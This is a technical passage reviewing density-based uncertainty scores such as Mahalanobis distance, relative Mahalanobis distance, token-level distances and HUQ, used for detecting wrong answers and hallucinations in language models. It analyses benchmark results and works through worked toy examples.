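The direction score is the closest of these to a density-based score because it has a reference set. It averages the direction from question to answer over verified pairs, then measures how well a new pair's direction matches that average. Its result is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval from 0.473 to 0.600. Two of the other methods are well below chance because they tend to give the misconception the better score.

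The classifier's 0.731 seems to contradict the prediction. Marín replies that the classifier relies on writing style, because the truthful answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more hedged than the false ones. This is plausible, but he reports no test on TruthfulQA in which truthful and false answers are matched for length and hedging. Without such a test, it is hard to say what result would count against the prediction.

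A second dataset gives somewhat better support. A non-expert answered 212 questions from memory, and Marín paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length. The correct answer was closer to the question than the false one in 88% of pairs for questions about how the world works, but in only 57% for subjects with a fixed form of answer, such as programming. Chance would give 50%. The non-expert's answer about how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works described the correction of misfolded proteins, which brings in vocabulary from a neighbouring field. Their answer about what the database command GROUP BY does described splitting a query across machines, in the same form as a correct answer. All the false answers came from one person, so the percentages may not generalise.

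The argument about training doesn't carry over directly to density-based scores, because a language model learns to predict the next token rather than to place related texts together. Its hidden representations may also contain information about truth that a sentence encoder's vectors lack. The comparison with sentence encoders still suggests that MD should do better on answers with foreign content than on answers with one fact swapped.

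RAGTruth allows a rough check of this, because its annotators marked whether each hallucination contradicts the source or merely lacks support in it. Agnimo and colleagues found that their 46 scores ranked in much the same order for both types, so there is no sign that density-based scores work well on invented content. However, a change that affects every score could be missed by comparing rankings, and RAGTruth's two labels match Marín's kinds only loosely.

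Models also learn some falsehoods. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* that hallucinations can occur at low uncertainty when a model's knowledge is systematically wrong or outdated. Such an answer can be typical and probable, and sampling the model again would often produce the same mistake.

The typicality explanation fits PreciseWikiQA well, since MD is at chance there. It fits RAGTruth less well. If right and wrong answers were equally typical, the AUROC would be near 0.5, but it is 0.27, so something else has to be pushing it below chance.

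### One Gaussian, many clusters

MD with a single Gaussian assumes that the reference vectors form one cloud. Darrin and colleagues argue in an appendix to *RAINPROOF* that this assumption is false for text generation. They support this with two plots of hidden representations from a translation model's encoder, reduced to two dimensions. The vectors form several groups, and the fitted mean doesn't coincide with any of them.

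Suppose half of the reference vectors cluster around −3 along one dimension and half around 3, and each cluster has a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0. The overall variance is the variance within each cluster plus the squared distance from its centre to the overall mean, which is 1 + 9 = 10. The table compares MD with the true density at three positions.

| Position | MD | True density |
|---|---|---|
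| 0 (between the clusters) | 0 | 0.004 |
| 3 (centre of a cluster) | 0.9 | 0.199 |
| 6 (beyond both clusters) | 3.6 | 0.002 |

As in the earlier example of news summaries and programming answers, the empty midpoint gets the lowest MD. But the point at 6 gets the highest, so a single Gaussian can still detect vectors outside all the clusters. Its mistakes are in the gaps between them.

This makes the explanation more convincing for unfamiliar inputs than for wrong answers. A text in a new language or on a new subject might well fall into a gap between clusters. For the explanation to apply to a wrong trivia answer, that answer would have to lie between the clusters of right answers, and the plots don't show where wrong answers lie. A wrong answer inside a cluster would still be rated as normal, even if every cluster were described perfectly.

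Clusters of unequal size could harm the score in another way. Suppose 90% of the reference vectors are in the cluster at −3 and 10% are in the one at 3. The mean moves to −2.4 and the variance falls to 4.24. The average MD is then 0.32 in the large cluster and 7.1 in the small one, so MD mostly measures which cluster an answer belongs to. If 60% of answers in the large cluster are wrong but only 20% in the small one, and MD can't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones within either cluster, its AUROC is about 0.43. A bigger difference in error rates, or clusters closer in size, could push it lower.

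RAGTruth's mix of three kinds of writing may produce part of its reversal in this way. Measuring the AUROC of MD within each kind would show whether it does. The clusters would be the cause if the AUROC were near 0.5 for all three, but not if it stayed near 0.27.

A partial test is to use a score that doesn't assume a single centre. Darrin and colleagues include one based on how similar the new input's vector is in direction to the closest-matching reference vector. If multiple clusters were the main problem, this score should beat MD. On a large translation model from Facebook, its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs was 0.70, compared with 0.62 for MD. On shifts between closely related languages, it did worse than MD, with 0.61 compared with 0.70. The comparison isn't clean, because this score also ignores the length of the vectors and the covariance. It still suggests that allowing for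 several clusters doesn't always help even with detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the cluster explanation for wrong answers remains a conjecture.

### The wrong reference set

The reference set is usually about 1,000 examples from the task. These can't represent what the model has learned, as an ideal reference set would, so a low density doesn't necessarily mean a gap in the model's training. One trivia fact may appear thousands of times in the training data and another never, but a reference set of trivia questions doesn't record that difference. Agnimo and colleagues list the data used for fitting and the background collection among the choices that may have affected their results.

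The mismatch could also reverse a score. The table shows the AUROC of MD for detecting wrong answers in the earlier example, with right answers centred at 0 and wrong answers at 1, when the proportions in the reference set change.

| Wrong answers in the reference set | Fitted centre | AUROC of MD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.39 |

Only the reference set differs between rows, while the model and test answers stay the same, so whether MD is slightly useful, useless or misleading depends on the reference set. In the same way, a reference set full of errors could push AUROCs below 0.5 in the hallucination study, although the share of errors doesn't explain which tasks have reversed scores.

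Using models whose training data is known is a better way to test whether a mismatched reference set is the main problem. Darrin and colleagues chose their translation models partly because the training sets were available, and fitted MD to examples from the same source. Among familiar inputs, MD was almost unrelated to translation quality. Its absolute correlation was 0.12 with BERTScore, which compares the vectors of the model's translation and a human translation, and 0.01 with COMET. Similarly, the BBC summariser's reference texts came from its own fine-tuning data, yet output RMD was still close to useless among the BBC articles.

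The reference set in these experiments was about as suitable as it could be, but the scores still failed to rank answers within a single domain. A better reference set alone is therefore not enough, at least for specialist models. However, the models were small, and the summariser started from a pre-trained model, so it had learned from more than its fine-tuning data. For a general model, an experiment is still needed that fits the density to a large sample of published pre-training data and tests it on trivia.

 

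Even that might not help much with isolated facts. The pre-training data of a large model surely contains many questions about minor poets. The region around such questions would be dense whether or not the data included this poet's birthplace, because one fact hardly changes the density of a region.

### Low density depends on the coordinates

Whether a text has low density depends on the coordinates used to represent it. This would be true even if someone had the ideal reference set and could describe its density perfectly, with any number of clusters.

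Take a quantity $x$ between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. The density is 1.8 at $x = 0.9$ and 0.2 at $x = 0.1$, so 0.1 looks like the more unusual value. Now describe the same quantity by $y = x^4$. No information is lost, since every $x$ has exactly one $y$. The density of $y$ is the density of $x$ divided by the slope of the map:

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{2x}{4x^3} = \frac{1}{2x^2}$$

Suppose $x$ has density $2x$ on $[0, 1]$, so 0.1 looks more unusual than 0.9. If we describe the same values by $y = x^4$, the density of $y$ is $1/(2x^2)$. This is 0.62 at $x = 0.9$ and 50 at $x = 0.1$, so now 0.9 looks more unusual. The probability of any event stays the same, but density is probability per unit of length, and the map squeezes the region near 0 into a tiny interval. With $y = x^2$ instead, the density would be 1 everywhere and no value would look unusual.

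Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model is not enough to identify unusual inputs. An invertible change of coordinates can alter which points have low density without changing the underlying distribution, so any success depends on a further assumption about the coordinates.

The argument followed a well-known and surprising result with image models. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) studied models that assign a density to a whole image. Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Yet Lee and colleagues separated the same two collections well with a plain distance computed from a classifier's hidden representations. The two methods differ in more than whether they use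 images or hidden representations, but the contrast shows how much can depend on that choice.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to the house-number pictures varying less than the photographs. MD has the same weakness. If familiar vectors have 100 independent entries with a variance of 1, their average MD is 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. Unfamiliar vectors with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 have an average MD of 25, so nearly all of them look more normal than any familiar vector. The density is highest at the centre, but in 100 dimensions the region around the centre is so small that familiar vectors almost never fall there.

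One possible fix is a two-sided score, which treats unusually low distances as suspicious too. This would catch the unfamiliar vectors in the example. It might also help on RAGTruth, where hallucinated answers tend to have low distances, but only if those distances are abnormally low and not just lower than those of faithful answers.

Each text keeps exactly the same MD if we apply the same invertible linear map to every vector and refit the Gaussian, but a nonlinear map can change it. Suppose the reference vectors are one-dimensional and follow a standard normal distribution, so the points −2 and 2 both have an MD of 4. If we replace each value $x$ with $e^x$ and refit, the MD becomes 7.1 for the point that was at 2 and 0.5 for the point that was at −2. Each layer of a language model applies a nonlinear map to its vectors, so moving to another layer can change the ranking of texts in a similar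 way.

Training shapes hidden representations so that the model can predict text, and the representations of similar texts tend to lie close together. This is a good reason to expect density to detect a new kind of text, as it often does, but a weaker reason to expect it to detect a false statement, because true and false statements can be similar in almost every way that matters for prediction.

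The most influential reply is to compare two densities. A change of coordinates divides both by the same slope, so their ratio stays the same. If the quantity $x$ has a background density of 1 everywhere, the ratio is 1.8 at 0.9 and 0.2 at 0.1. After the map to $x^4$, the background densities at those two points are 0.34 and 250, but the ratios are still 1.8 and 0.2. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used such a ratio to fix failures like the one with house numbers. RMD applies the same idea to hidden representations, but a curved map can still change its score, because the two Gaussians refitted after the map are no longer the same two distributions.

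A ratio also has to compare the right two things. To find wrong answers, the relevant ratio is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid h)}{P(\text{right} \mid h)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}(h)}{p_{\text{right}}(h)} + \text{const.}$$

Estimating how right and wrong answers differ in density requires graded answers. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) instead compares how well an answer fits the task data with how well it fits background data. On TriviaQA, right and wrong answers both resemble the task data, and RMD does no better than Mahalanobis distance (MD).

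Density depends on the choice of coordinates. That is a mathematical fact, but its role in the failures on wrong answers is a conjecture. Because of this dependence, a density score isn't guaranteed to work, but that doesn't mean it will fail. Scores from the same kind of final-layer vectors were useful on school mathematics and useless on trivia, and the dependence on coordinates doesn't explain the difference.

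### Position or spread?

These explanations all concern where a vector lies. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) suggest that an error may instead change the spread of a model's internal measurements. They built a detector for malicious inputs and tried it on TruthfulQA to see whether it would also detect wrong answers.

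The detector looks at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any answer. It works in three steps:

1. For each pair of neighbouring layers, subtract one vector from the next and compute a simplified MD of the difference, using each entry's variance but ignoring correlations.
2. Rescale these distances so that each layer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference questions. Every question now has a profile with one number per layer.
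3. Compute an MD for the whole profile, this time with correlations between layers.

Min and colleagues tested on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They also took the reference questions from TruthfulQA, in five rounds, holding out the test questions each time. A mismatch between the reference and test tasks therefore can't explain the results.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
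|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 29.1% | 40.1% | 38.4% |
| AUROC of the profile's MD | 0.567 | 0.580 | 0.475 |
| Highest AUROC of any single layer | 0.594 | 0.618 | 0.576 |
| Spread across layers, correct answers | 0.666 | 0.678 | 0.806 |
| Spread across layers, wrong answers | 0.754 | 0.721 | 0.801 |
| p-value for the difference in spread | 0.0002 | 0.062 | 0.757 |

The MD's AUROC is close to chance for all three models. With 817 questions, the standard error is about 0.02, so the results for Llama and Qwen probably reflect a real but weak signal, while the result for Gemma is consistent with no signal. On Qwen, accuracy falls steadily from 48.0% in the quarter of questions with the lowest MD to 30.2% in the quarter with the highest. On Llama, it falls from 35.8% to 21.0%, though not steadily. On Gemma, the quarter with the highest MD has the best accuracy, at 42.9%.

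Min and colleagues expected the position measure to fail. They argue that a malicious input is already unusual when the model processes it, whereas a hallucination depends on what the model has learned and appears only during generation. They propose spread across layers as the missing signal, because it was about 13% larger for wrong answers on Llama. But the evidence is thin. The difference was 6% on Qwen, where it could be due to chance, and there was essentially no difference on Gemma.

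They also report much larger ratios, from 1.49 to 1.73, but for a different quantity, which is how much the distances at one layer vary between questions. They average these ratios only over layers where the difference was significant, which were 8 of 32 layers for Llama, 5 of 28 for Qwen and 4 of 42 for Gemma. This selection makes the ratios look larger than they are for the model as a whole. Even a true ratio of 1.73 would be a weak signal. If right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same centre, and the variance for wrong answers is 1.73 times as large, ranking answers by distance from the centre gives an AUROC of only 0.59.

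Position and spread are also less separate than the proposal implies. With four layers and no correlations, the profile (1, 1, 1, 1), which has shifted without spreading, has an MD of 4. So does (1, −1, 1, −1), which has spread around an average of 0. Doubling the second profile's entries raises its MD to 16 but leaves its average at 0. If neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together, accounting for correlations raises the uneven profile's MD further. A wider spread should therefore raise the MD somewhat, which may be why the MD was weakly informative for Llama and Qwen, the two models whose wrong answers had the wider spread.

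A direct test would rank the questions by the spread of their profiles and report an AUROC for each model. Min and colleagues leave this test for future work. Their measurements stop before the first token of the answer, so such a score would be the same for every answer the model might write to a given question. At best, it could predict that the model is likely to answer that question wrongly.

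## Does scoring each token separately help?

Pooling averages an answer's token vectors and then computes one distance. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead computed a distance for every token and averaged the distances. This ranked answers better than pooling did on ten of eleven datasets, but their method also used correctness labels to choose the reference answers. In an independent test of the relative version on a smaller model, four of six AUROCs were near or below chance, and perplexity did better on all six datasets.

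### From token distances to an answer score

The average token-level Mahalanobis distance (ATMD) takes four steps:

1. Have the model answer a set of training prompts, and record the vector of every answer token at every layer.
2. For each layer $\ell$, compute the mean $\mu_\ell$ and covariance $\Sigma_\ell$ of all these token vectors, ignoring which answer each one came from.
3. For a new answer, compute the MD of each token's vector at that layer.
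4. Average these distances over the answer.

For an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, where token $i$ has the vector $h_i$ at layer $\ell$, the score is

$$\text{ATMD}_\ell(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} (h_i - \mu_\ell)^T\, \Sigma_\ell^{-1} (h_i - \mu_\ell)$$

The relative version, ATRMD, subtracts each token's MD to a background Gaussian before averaging. Vazhentsev and colleagues fit that Gaussian to all tokens the model generates for prompts from a background set.

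A little algebra shows how ATMD relates to pooling. If $\bar h$ is the average of the answer's token vectors, then

$$\text{ATMD}_\ell(y) = (\bar h - \mu_\ell)^T\, \Sigma_\ell^{-1} (\bar h - \mu_\ell) + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} (h_i - \bar h)^T\, \Sigma_\ell^{-1} (h_i - \bar h)$$

The first term is a distance for the pooled vector, scaled by the covariance of single tokens instead of whole answers. The second term measures how much the tokens vary within the answer, information that pooling discards. One odd token raises the second term, but a varied vocabulary does too, so a correct answer full of names and numbers could also get a high score.

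Averaging token distances also removes the tendency of short answers to land far from the centre. If the tokens of short and long answers follow the same distribution, their expected ATMD does not depend on length. However, long reference answers count for more in the fit, since a 100-token answer supplies fifty times as many vectors as a 2-token one.

### How pooling hides one odd token

*HaluNet* (2025), a hallucination detector, is based on the idea that a model's uncertainty may be concentrated in only a few tokens of its answer. If so, pooling could hide it. Suppose each token vector has a single entry, the sum of an offset shared by the whole answer and noise specific to that token, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that an answer has 20 tokens and one token's entry is shifted by 6.

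The pooled vector moves by 6/20 = 0.3. Pooled vectors of normal 20-token answers have a variance of 1 + 1/20 = 1.05, so the expected pooled MD rises by 0.3²/1.05, or about 0.09. A single token has a variance of 2, so the expected MD of the shifted token rises by 6²/2 = 18, and the average MD over the answer's 20 tokens rises by 18/20 = 0.9.

| | Pooled MD | Average token MD |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for normal answers | 1 | 1 |
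| Standard deviation for normal answers | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| Expected rise when one token shifts by 6 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| AUROC for detecting the shifted answer | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The example assumes that all answers have the same length, that the fitted Gaussians are exactly right, and that the error moves one token a long way. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the rise in the average token MD is $(L+1)/2$ times the rise in the pooled MD. This factor is 10.5 for 20 tokens and 2.5 for 4 tokens. For a one-token answer, the two scores are identical.

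The advantage also disappears if the error shifts the whole answer. When all 20 tokens shift by 2, both scores detect the error with an AUROC of about 0.85. The advantage depends partly on the shared offset. Without it, shifting one token by 6 raises both scores by 1.8, but the token score still detects the error better because it varies less among normal answers.

Detection is much harder with real vectors than in this one-dimensional example. If a vector has 4,096 independent entries that each behave like the one above, the average token MD of normal answers has a standard deviation of about 49, so a rise of 0.9 would be too small to notice. The odd token's own distance would have to rise by about 1,150, from a normal value of 4,096, to stand out about as clearly as in the example. If the wrong token is a typical one, such as "Sydney" in an answer about Australia's capital, its distance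 may not rise at all.

Even a long false phrase may contain only one unusual token. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) compares hallucinated tokens by their position in a false span, using signals such as entropy and token probability. As the title indicates, the first token differs from the later ones. This makes sense, because once a model has started to write the wrong surname, the rest of the name follows naturally. If density behaves the same way, averaging over the answer still dilutes the signal. In the example, averaging turns a rise of 18 into 0.9.

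### Which layer works best?

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and found that the pooled scores usually did best at the final layer. In most cases their PRRs were close to zero or negative. GSM8k was again the exception, though even there sequence probability did better. Using the final layer therefore probably does not explain the poor pooled results that Vashurin and colleagues found.

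Token scores, by contrast, usually did best at a middle layer on both models. The two exceptions were Gemma on MMLU and Gemma on the SAMSum chat dialogues, where the final layer was best. SAMSum was also the only dataset where token scoring had no advantage over pooling.

One possible reason is that a token's vector depends heavily on the current word in the first layers and on the next word in the final layer. A comma and a surname would therefore have very different vectors in these layers, regardless of the answer's content. A single Gaussian fitted to all tokens would then mostly measure how common each word is. Middle layers may represent more of the content. Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

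Classifiers also worked best on the middle layers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) trained logistic regressions on hidden representations to detect hallucinations in three datasets. The best layer was between 12 and 14 for Llama 3.1 8B (which has 32 layers), between 14 and 16 for Mistral 7B, and 18 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The AUROCs at those layers ranged from 0.937 to 0.963.

These classifiers learned from labelled examples, and each result is for the best layer, so the results are weak evidence of how well an unsupervised score would do. But they suggest that middle layers contain much more information about errors than a distance from the centre captures. If hallucinations mainly shift the mean of the vectors, as the title claims, a classifier can learn the direction of the shift. MD adds up deviations in all directions, so variation in the others can easily hide a small shift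 in one.

A user without graded answers could pick a middle layer. That would usually be a good choice, but the user couldn't detect exceptions like Gemma on MMLU.

### Fitting only to correct answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues also fitted the task's Gaussian only to tokens from good reference answers. On SciQ (a set of science questions), CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8k, an answer counted as good if it matched the correct one exactly. On the other six datasets, it needed an AlignScore above 0.3, a fairly lenient threshold.

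The filter consistently improved the token scores. It helped most on TruthfulQA and on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions with long answers, where it added 0.2 to 0.3 to the PRR. That gain is large compared with the PRR of sequence probability on Llama, which was 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.36 on MedQUAD with AlignScore as the quality measure.

An improvement makes sense because wrong reference answers can pull the fitted centre towards errors, as in the earlier example with a mixed reference set.

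But the filter uses correctness labels, so the filtered score is no longer unsupervised. Where AlignScore provides the labels, it is used both to choose the reference answers and to grade the test answers. If AlignScore rates some style of answer too highly, the filter will tend to select answers in that style, and the score's PRR may be higher as a result.

The version without the filter, which Vazhentsev and colleagues call "raw", is the fair test of the unsupervised idea. It did consistently worse than the filtered version. They show its results only as curves in a plot and don't discuss it separately in their written comparison with pooling. The clearest claim for token scoring is therefore about a method that uses labels, and how much the unsupervised version gains is harder to tell.

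Vazhentsev and colleagues also varied the AlignScore threshold and found that it generally made little difference, but on MedQUAD 0.3 was clearly better than the alternatives. They say that a threshold of 0.1 lets in wrong answers and one of 0.8 excludes right ones, and that both distort the fitted mean and covariance.

This test covers only their supervised methods, which combine distances from all layers with sequence probability. A regression can give less weight to a badly fitted distance and more to the probability, so the test may understate the harm from a poor threshold. ATMD uses only distances and could well be more sensitive.

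### Where the improvement comes from

Token scoring beat pooling on MMLU, where the models generate at most three tokens and the factor $(L+1)/2$ is therefore at most 2. It made no difference on SAMSum, where a summary can have up to 128 tokens. These results don't fit the explanation that pooling fails only because it hides odd tokens, since token scoring would then help most on long answers and hardly at all on very short ones.

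Another possible reason is that token scoring gives the fit many more vectors. TruthfulQA provided only 408 training questions, so pooling gives 408 vectors in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, while the same answers can supply up to about 52,000 token vectors before filtering. If the vectors were independent and Gaussian, going from 5,000 pooled vectors to 15,000 token vectors on MMLU would cut the average overestimate of the inverse covariance from a factor of about 5.5 to about 1.4. Tokens from the same answer are far from independent, so the real benefit is smaller, but it could still be substantial.

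The filter may also contribute. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe it only for the token scores, so the pooled scores presumably used all the reference answers, right and wrong. Pooled MD and ATMD would then differ in when the averaging happens, how many vectors go into the fit, and whether wrong reference answers are excluded.

Two further comparisons would help separate these explanations. Fitting a pooled score to the filtered answers would show how much the filter helps without token scoring. Fitting a token score to one random token per answer would use the same number of vectors as pooling. If that score kept most of the advantage over pooling, the extra data would not be the main reason for the advantage.

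### Tests by other groups

The comparison of 46 scores by Agnimo and colleagues doesn't settle whether scoring each token separately helps, because all of its density-based scores use pooled vectors. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. They included ATRMD in a comparison on Gemma 3 4B, an instruction-tuned model about half the size of those in the original study. The table gives AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones. The last row is their own method, which they trained on graded answers.

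| Score | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA | SimpleQuestions | SciQ | GSM8k | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATRMD | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

ATRMD averages 0.52 and perplexity 0.66. ATRMD comes close to perplexity only on CommonsenseQA and GSM8k, and the GSM8k result is weak evidence because none of the eight existing scores in the comparison got above 0.56 on it. ATRMD is below chance on the three sets of factual questions without an exam format (the first three columns).

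This is a poor result for token scoring, though a badly chosen layer or unfiltered reference answers could explain part of it. Both affected the results a lot in the original study, and the lowest AUROC is on TruthfulQA, one of the two datasets where filtering helped most. The TruthfulQA figure is also imprecise because Xu and colleagues tested on only a tenth of the 817 questions. Still, if the score works only with the right layer and a filtered reference set, it is much less useful to someone without labels.

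Xu and colleagues' own method uses token-level distances differently, replacing each token's hidden representation with measurements of how the vector changes from layer to layer. These include how much the feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that many researchers think store facts) contribute to the vector and how far they rotate it. They also include the angles between the vector and the average vectors for right and wrong answers. For a 32-layer model, this gives 252 numbers per token, far fewer than the thousands in a hidden representation.

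They then fit two Gaussians to these measurements, one for tokens from right answers and one for tokens from wrong answers, and compute each token's distance to both. This comes closer to the ratio that matters for finding errors, the density of wrong answers divided by the density of right ones. But most tokens in a wrong answer are ordinary, so the two Gaussians are bound to overlap a good deal.

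The method beat every other score in the comparison on all six datasets, but only by 0.01 on CommonsenseQA. Because it feeds the distances and the token's probability into a trained model, its success could come from the labels, the new measurements or the probabilities as much as from scoring tokens separately.

In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a supervised version of ATMD that also uses sequence probability. Its average AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.746, compared with 0.767 for a classifier trained on only the last token's hidden representation. In this supervised setting, a distance for every token was therefore slightly less informative than the full vector for one token.

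They also object to any averaging over tokens. Their example is the false statement "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country". They measure how widely each token's vectors spread across the layers. The spread starts high, settles, and then jumps at "Portugal". Averaging over the sentence would hide this jump, so their detector processes the measurements in order. It too needs graded answers for training.

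A simpler alternative that needs no labels is to score each answer by its largest token distance, as Seligmann and colleagues did for the planned movements of their robots. In the one-dimensional example, this would raise the AUROC from 0.85 to roughly 0.97. Real answers are harder to score this way, because a rare but correct surname could easily have the largest distance. Taking the maximum would also bring back the dependence on length that averaging had removed, because longer answers have more tokens that could be extreme and so tend to score higher.

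## What is gained by adding token probabilities and correctness labels?

Combining a density-based score with the model's token probabilities helps when the data mixes familiar and unfamiliar texts, and often when answers are long. On short factual questions, most of the combined score's predictive power usually comes from the token probabilities. Correctness labels can help more, because they show which distances predict errors and whether a larger distance makes an error more or less likely. However, weights learned from labels on one set of tasks often do worse on another.

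### Adding ranks instead of raw scores

Perplexity and relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) have very different scales, so their sum would depend almost entirely on RMD. Ren and colleagues added their percentile ranks instead. A score's percentile rank is its position in the sorted list of all scores, as a percentage of the list's length. With three answers, the possible percentile ranks are 33, 67 and 100.

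| Answer | Perplexity | RMD | Raw sum | Percentile ranks | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 400 | 401.1 | 33 and 100 | 133 |
| B | 1.6 | 20 | 21.6 | 67 and 33 | 100 |
| C | 2.4 | 350 | 352.4 | 100 and 67 | 167 |

The raw sum orders the answers as RMD alone does, with A the most uncertain. The rank sum makes C the most uncertain, because C is high on both scores while the model was confident about A. Ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between scores, so A's rank sum would still be 133 if its RMD were 40,000. Ranking also requires other answers, so a live system would have to compare each new answer with a stored list.

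Ren and colleagues also fitted a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity, input RMD and output RMD. They trained it on a random tenth of the data, using ROUGE-1 or BLEURT to measure quality. The table gives Kendall's τ with human ratings for summaries and with BLEURT for translations.

| Score | BBC summaries | All summaries merged | Translations, training domain | All translations merged |
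|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Rank sum of the two | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.422 | 0.318 | 0.352 |

On the merged summaries, the rank sum beats perplexity by a wide margin. Its lead over RMD is only 0.03, which is about the standard error of a single correlation computed from 400 rated summaries, so the difference could be due to chance. On the BBC summaries alone, neither combination beats perplexity.

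The regression performs about as well as the rank sum, although only the regression needs quality labels. With just three features to weigh, it had little to learn from them.

### Do the two scores measure different kinds of uncertainty?

Ren and colleagues argue that perplexity estimates aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity or noise), while distance from the reference set estimates epistemic uncertainty (gaps in knowledge). On this view, the combination works because it covers both kinds.

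Trivia questions are a good test of this argument because they usually have one correct answer, so a wrong answer mostly reflects a gap in the model's knowledge. On TriviaQA, Vashurin and colleagues found that sequence probability ranked answers well and Mahalanobis distance (MD) did slightly worse than chance, although the argument implies that the density-based score should do better. A model that lacks a fact often spreads its probability over several candidates, so token probabilities reflect epistemic uncertainty too.

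A simpler explanation is that density mainly identifies the kind of text, while probability helps to rank answers of the same kind. This fits the table, where the combinations perform much better than perplexity on merged data but almost no better within a single domain.

Whether adding two scores helps depends on how informative each one is and how much of their information is shared. Suppose that, on each score, wrong answers follow a bell curve centred one standard deviation above the curve for right answers. Each score alone then has an AUROC of 0.76. If the scores are otherwise independent, their sum has an AUROC of 0.84. But if the second score is pure noise with the same spread, the sum has an AUROC of 0.69, worse than the first score alone.

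Input RMD behaved almost like noise on the BBC summaries. Its τ was only 0.015, and adding its rank to that of perplexity lowered τ from 0.256 to 0.186, while adding pure noise would have lowered it to about 0.18. An equal-weight sum is therefore a poor choice for a system that handles only one familiar kind of text.

### A rule that depends on familiarity

Ren and colleagues also found that perplexity predicts quality less well as texts become less familiar. A fixed sum can't adjust for this, but Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification (HUQ), a method from earlier work on text classifiers, uses different rules for familiar and unfamiliar answers.

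In the version that Vazhentsev and colleagues describe, $u$ is one minus the sequence probability and $d$ is a density-based score. $R$ gives a score's rank among all held-out answers, and $R_F$ its rank among only the familiar ones:

$$\text{HUQ} = \begin{cases} R_F(u) & \text{if } d \le \delta_{\min} \text{ and } u \le \delta_{\max} \\ R(u) & \text{if } d \le \delta_{\min} \text{ and } u > \delta_{\max} \\ (1-\alpha)\,R(d) + \alpha\,R(u) & \text{if } d > \delta_{\min} \end{cases}$$

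HUQ treats an answer as familiar if its density-based score $d$ is at most $\delta_{\min}$. For familiar answers, it uses only the probability. For unfamiliar answers, it takes a weighted average of both ranks. Vazhentsev and colleagues choose the two thresholds and the weight $\alpha$ on held-out answers with known quality, so HUQ needs correctness labels even when the density-based score doesn't.

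Suppose 600 of 1,000 held-out answers are familiar and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The table applies the rule to the same three answers and a fourth, with made-up ranks.

| Answer | Rank by $u$ | Rank by $d$ | Average rank | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: confident, unfamiliar | 100 | 950 | 525 | 525 |
| B: fairly confident, familiar | 500 (350 among familiar answers) | 300 | 400 | 350 |
| C: hesitant, unfamiliar | 900 | 800 | 850 | 850 |
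| D: hesitant, familiar | 880 | 200 | 540 | 880 |

The two methods disagree most about D. Averaging the ranks makes D look fairly safe because it resembles the reference set, while HUQ gives it the highest uncertainty of the four. HUQ's score is sensible if resemblance to the reference set is weak evidence of correctness, as the results within single tasks suggest.

### The hybrid on single tasks

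Vashurin and colleagues tested HUQ-MD, the version of HUQ that uses plain MD, in their benchmark. The table gives the PRR for Mistral 7B, then for Stable LM 2 12B.

| Task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | MD | HUQ-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.24 | −0.04 / −0.03 | 0.28 / 0.24 |
| TriviaQA | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.55 | −0.14 / −0.14 | 0.64 / 0.55 |
| MMLU | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.47 / 0.41 | −0.04 / −0.02 | 0.47 / 0.41 |
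| GSM8k | 0.47 / 0.35 | 0.31 / 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.29 | 0.48 / 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.47 / 0.42 |

HUQ-MD is one of the best methods in the benchmark on question answering, but adding MD changed almost nothing on CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, where HUQ-MD's PRR is within 0.01 of perplexity's for both models. Adding MD did help on GSM8k, the one task where MD was informative by itself. There HUQ-MD beats both perplexity and MD on both models, and its PRR of 0.50 on Stable LM is the best of any method on that task.

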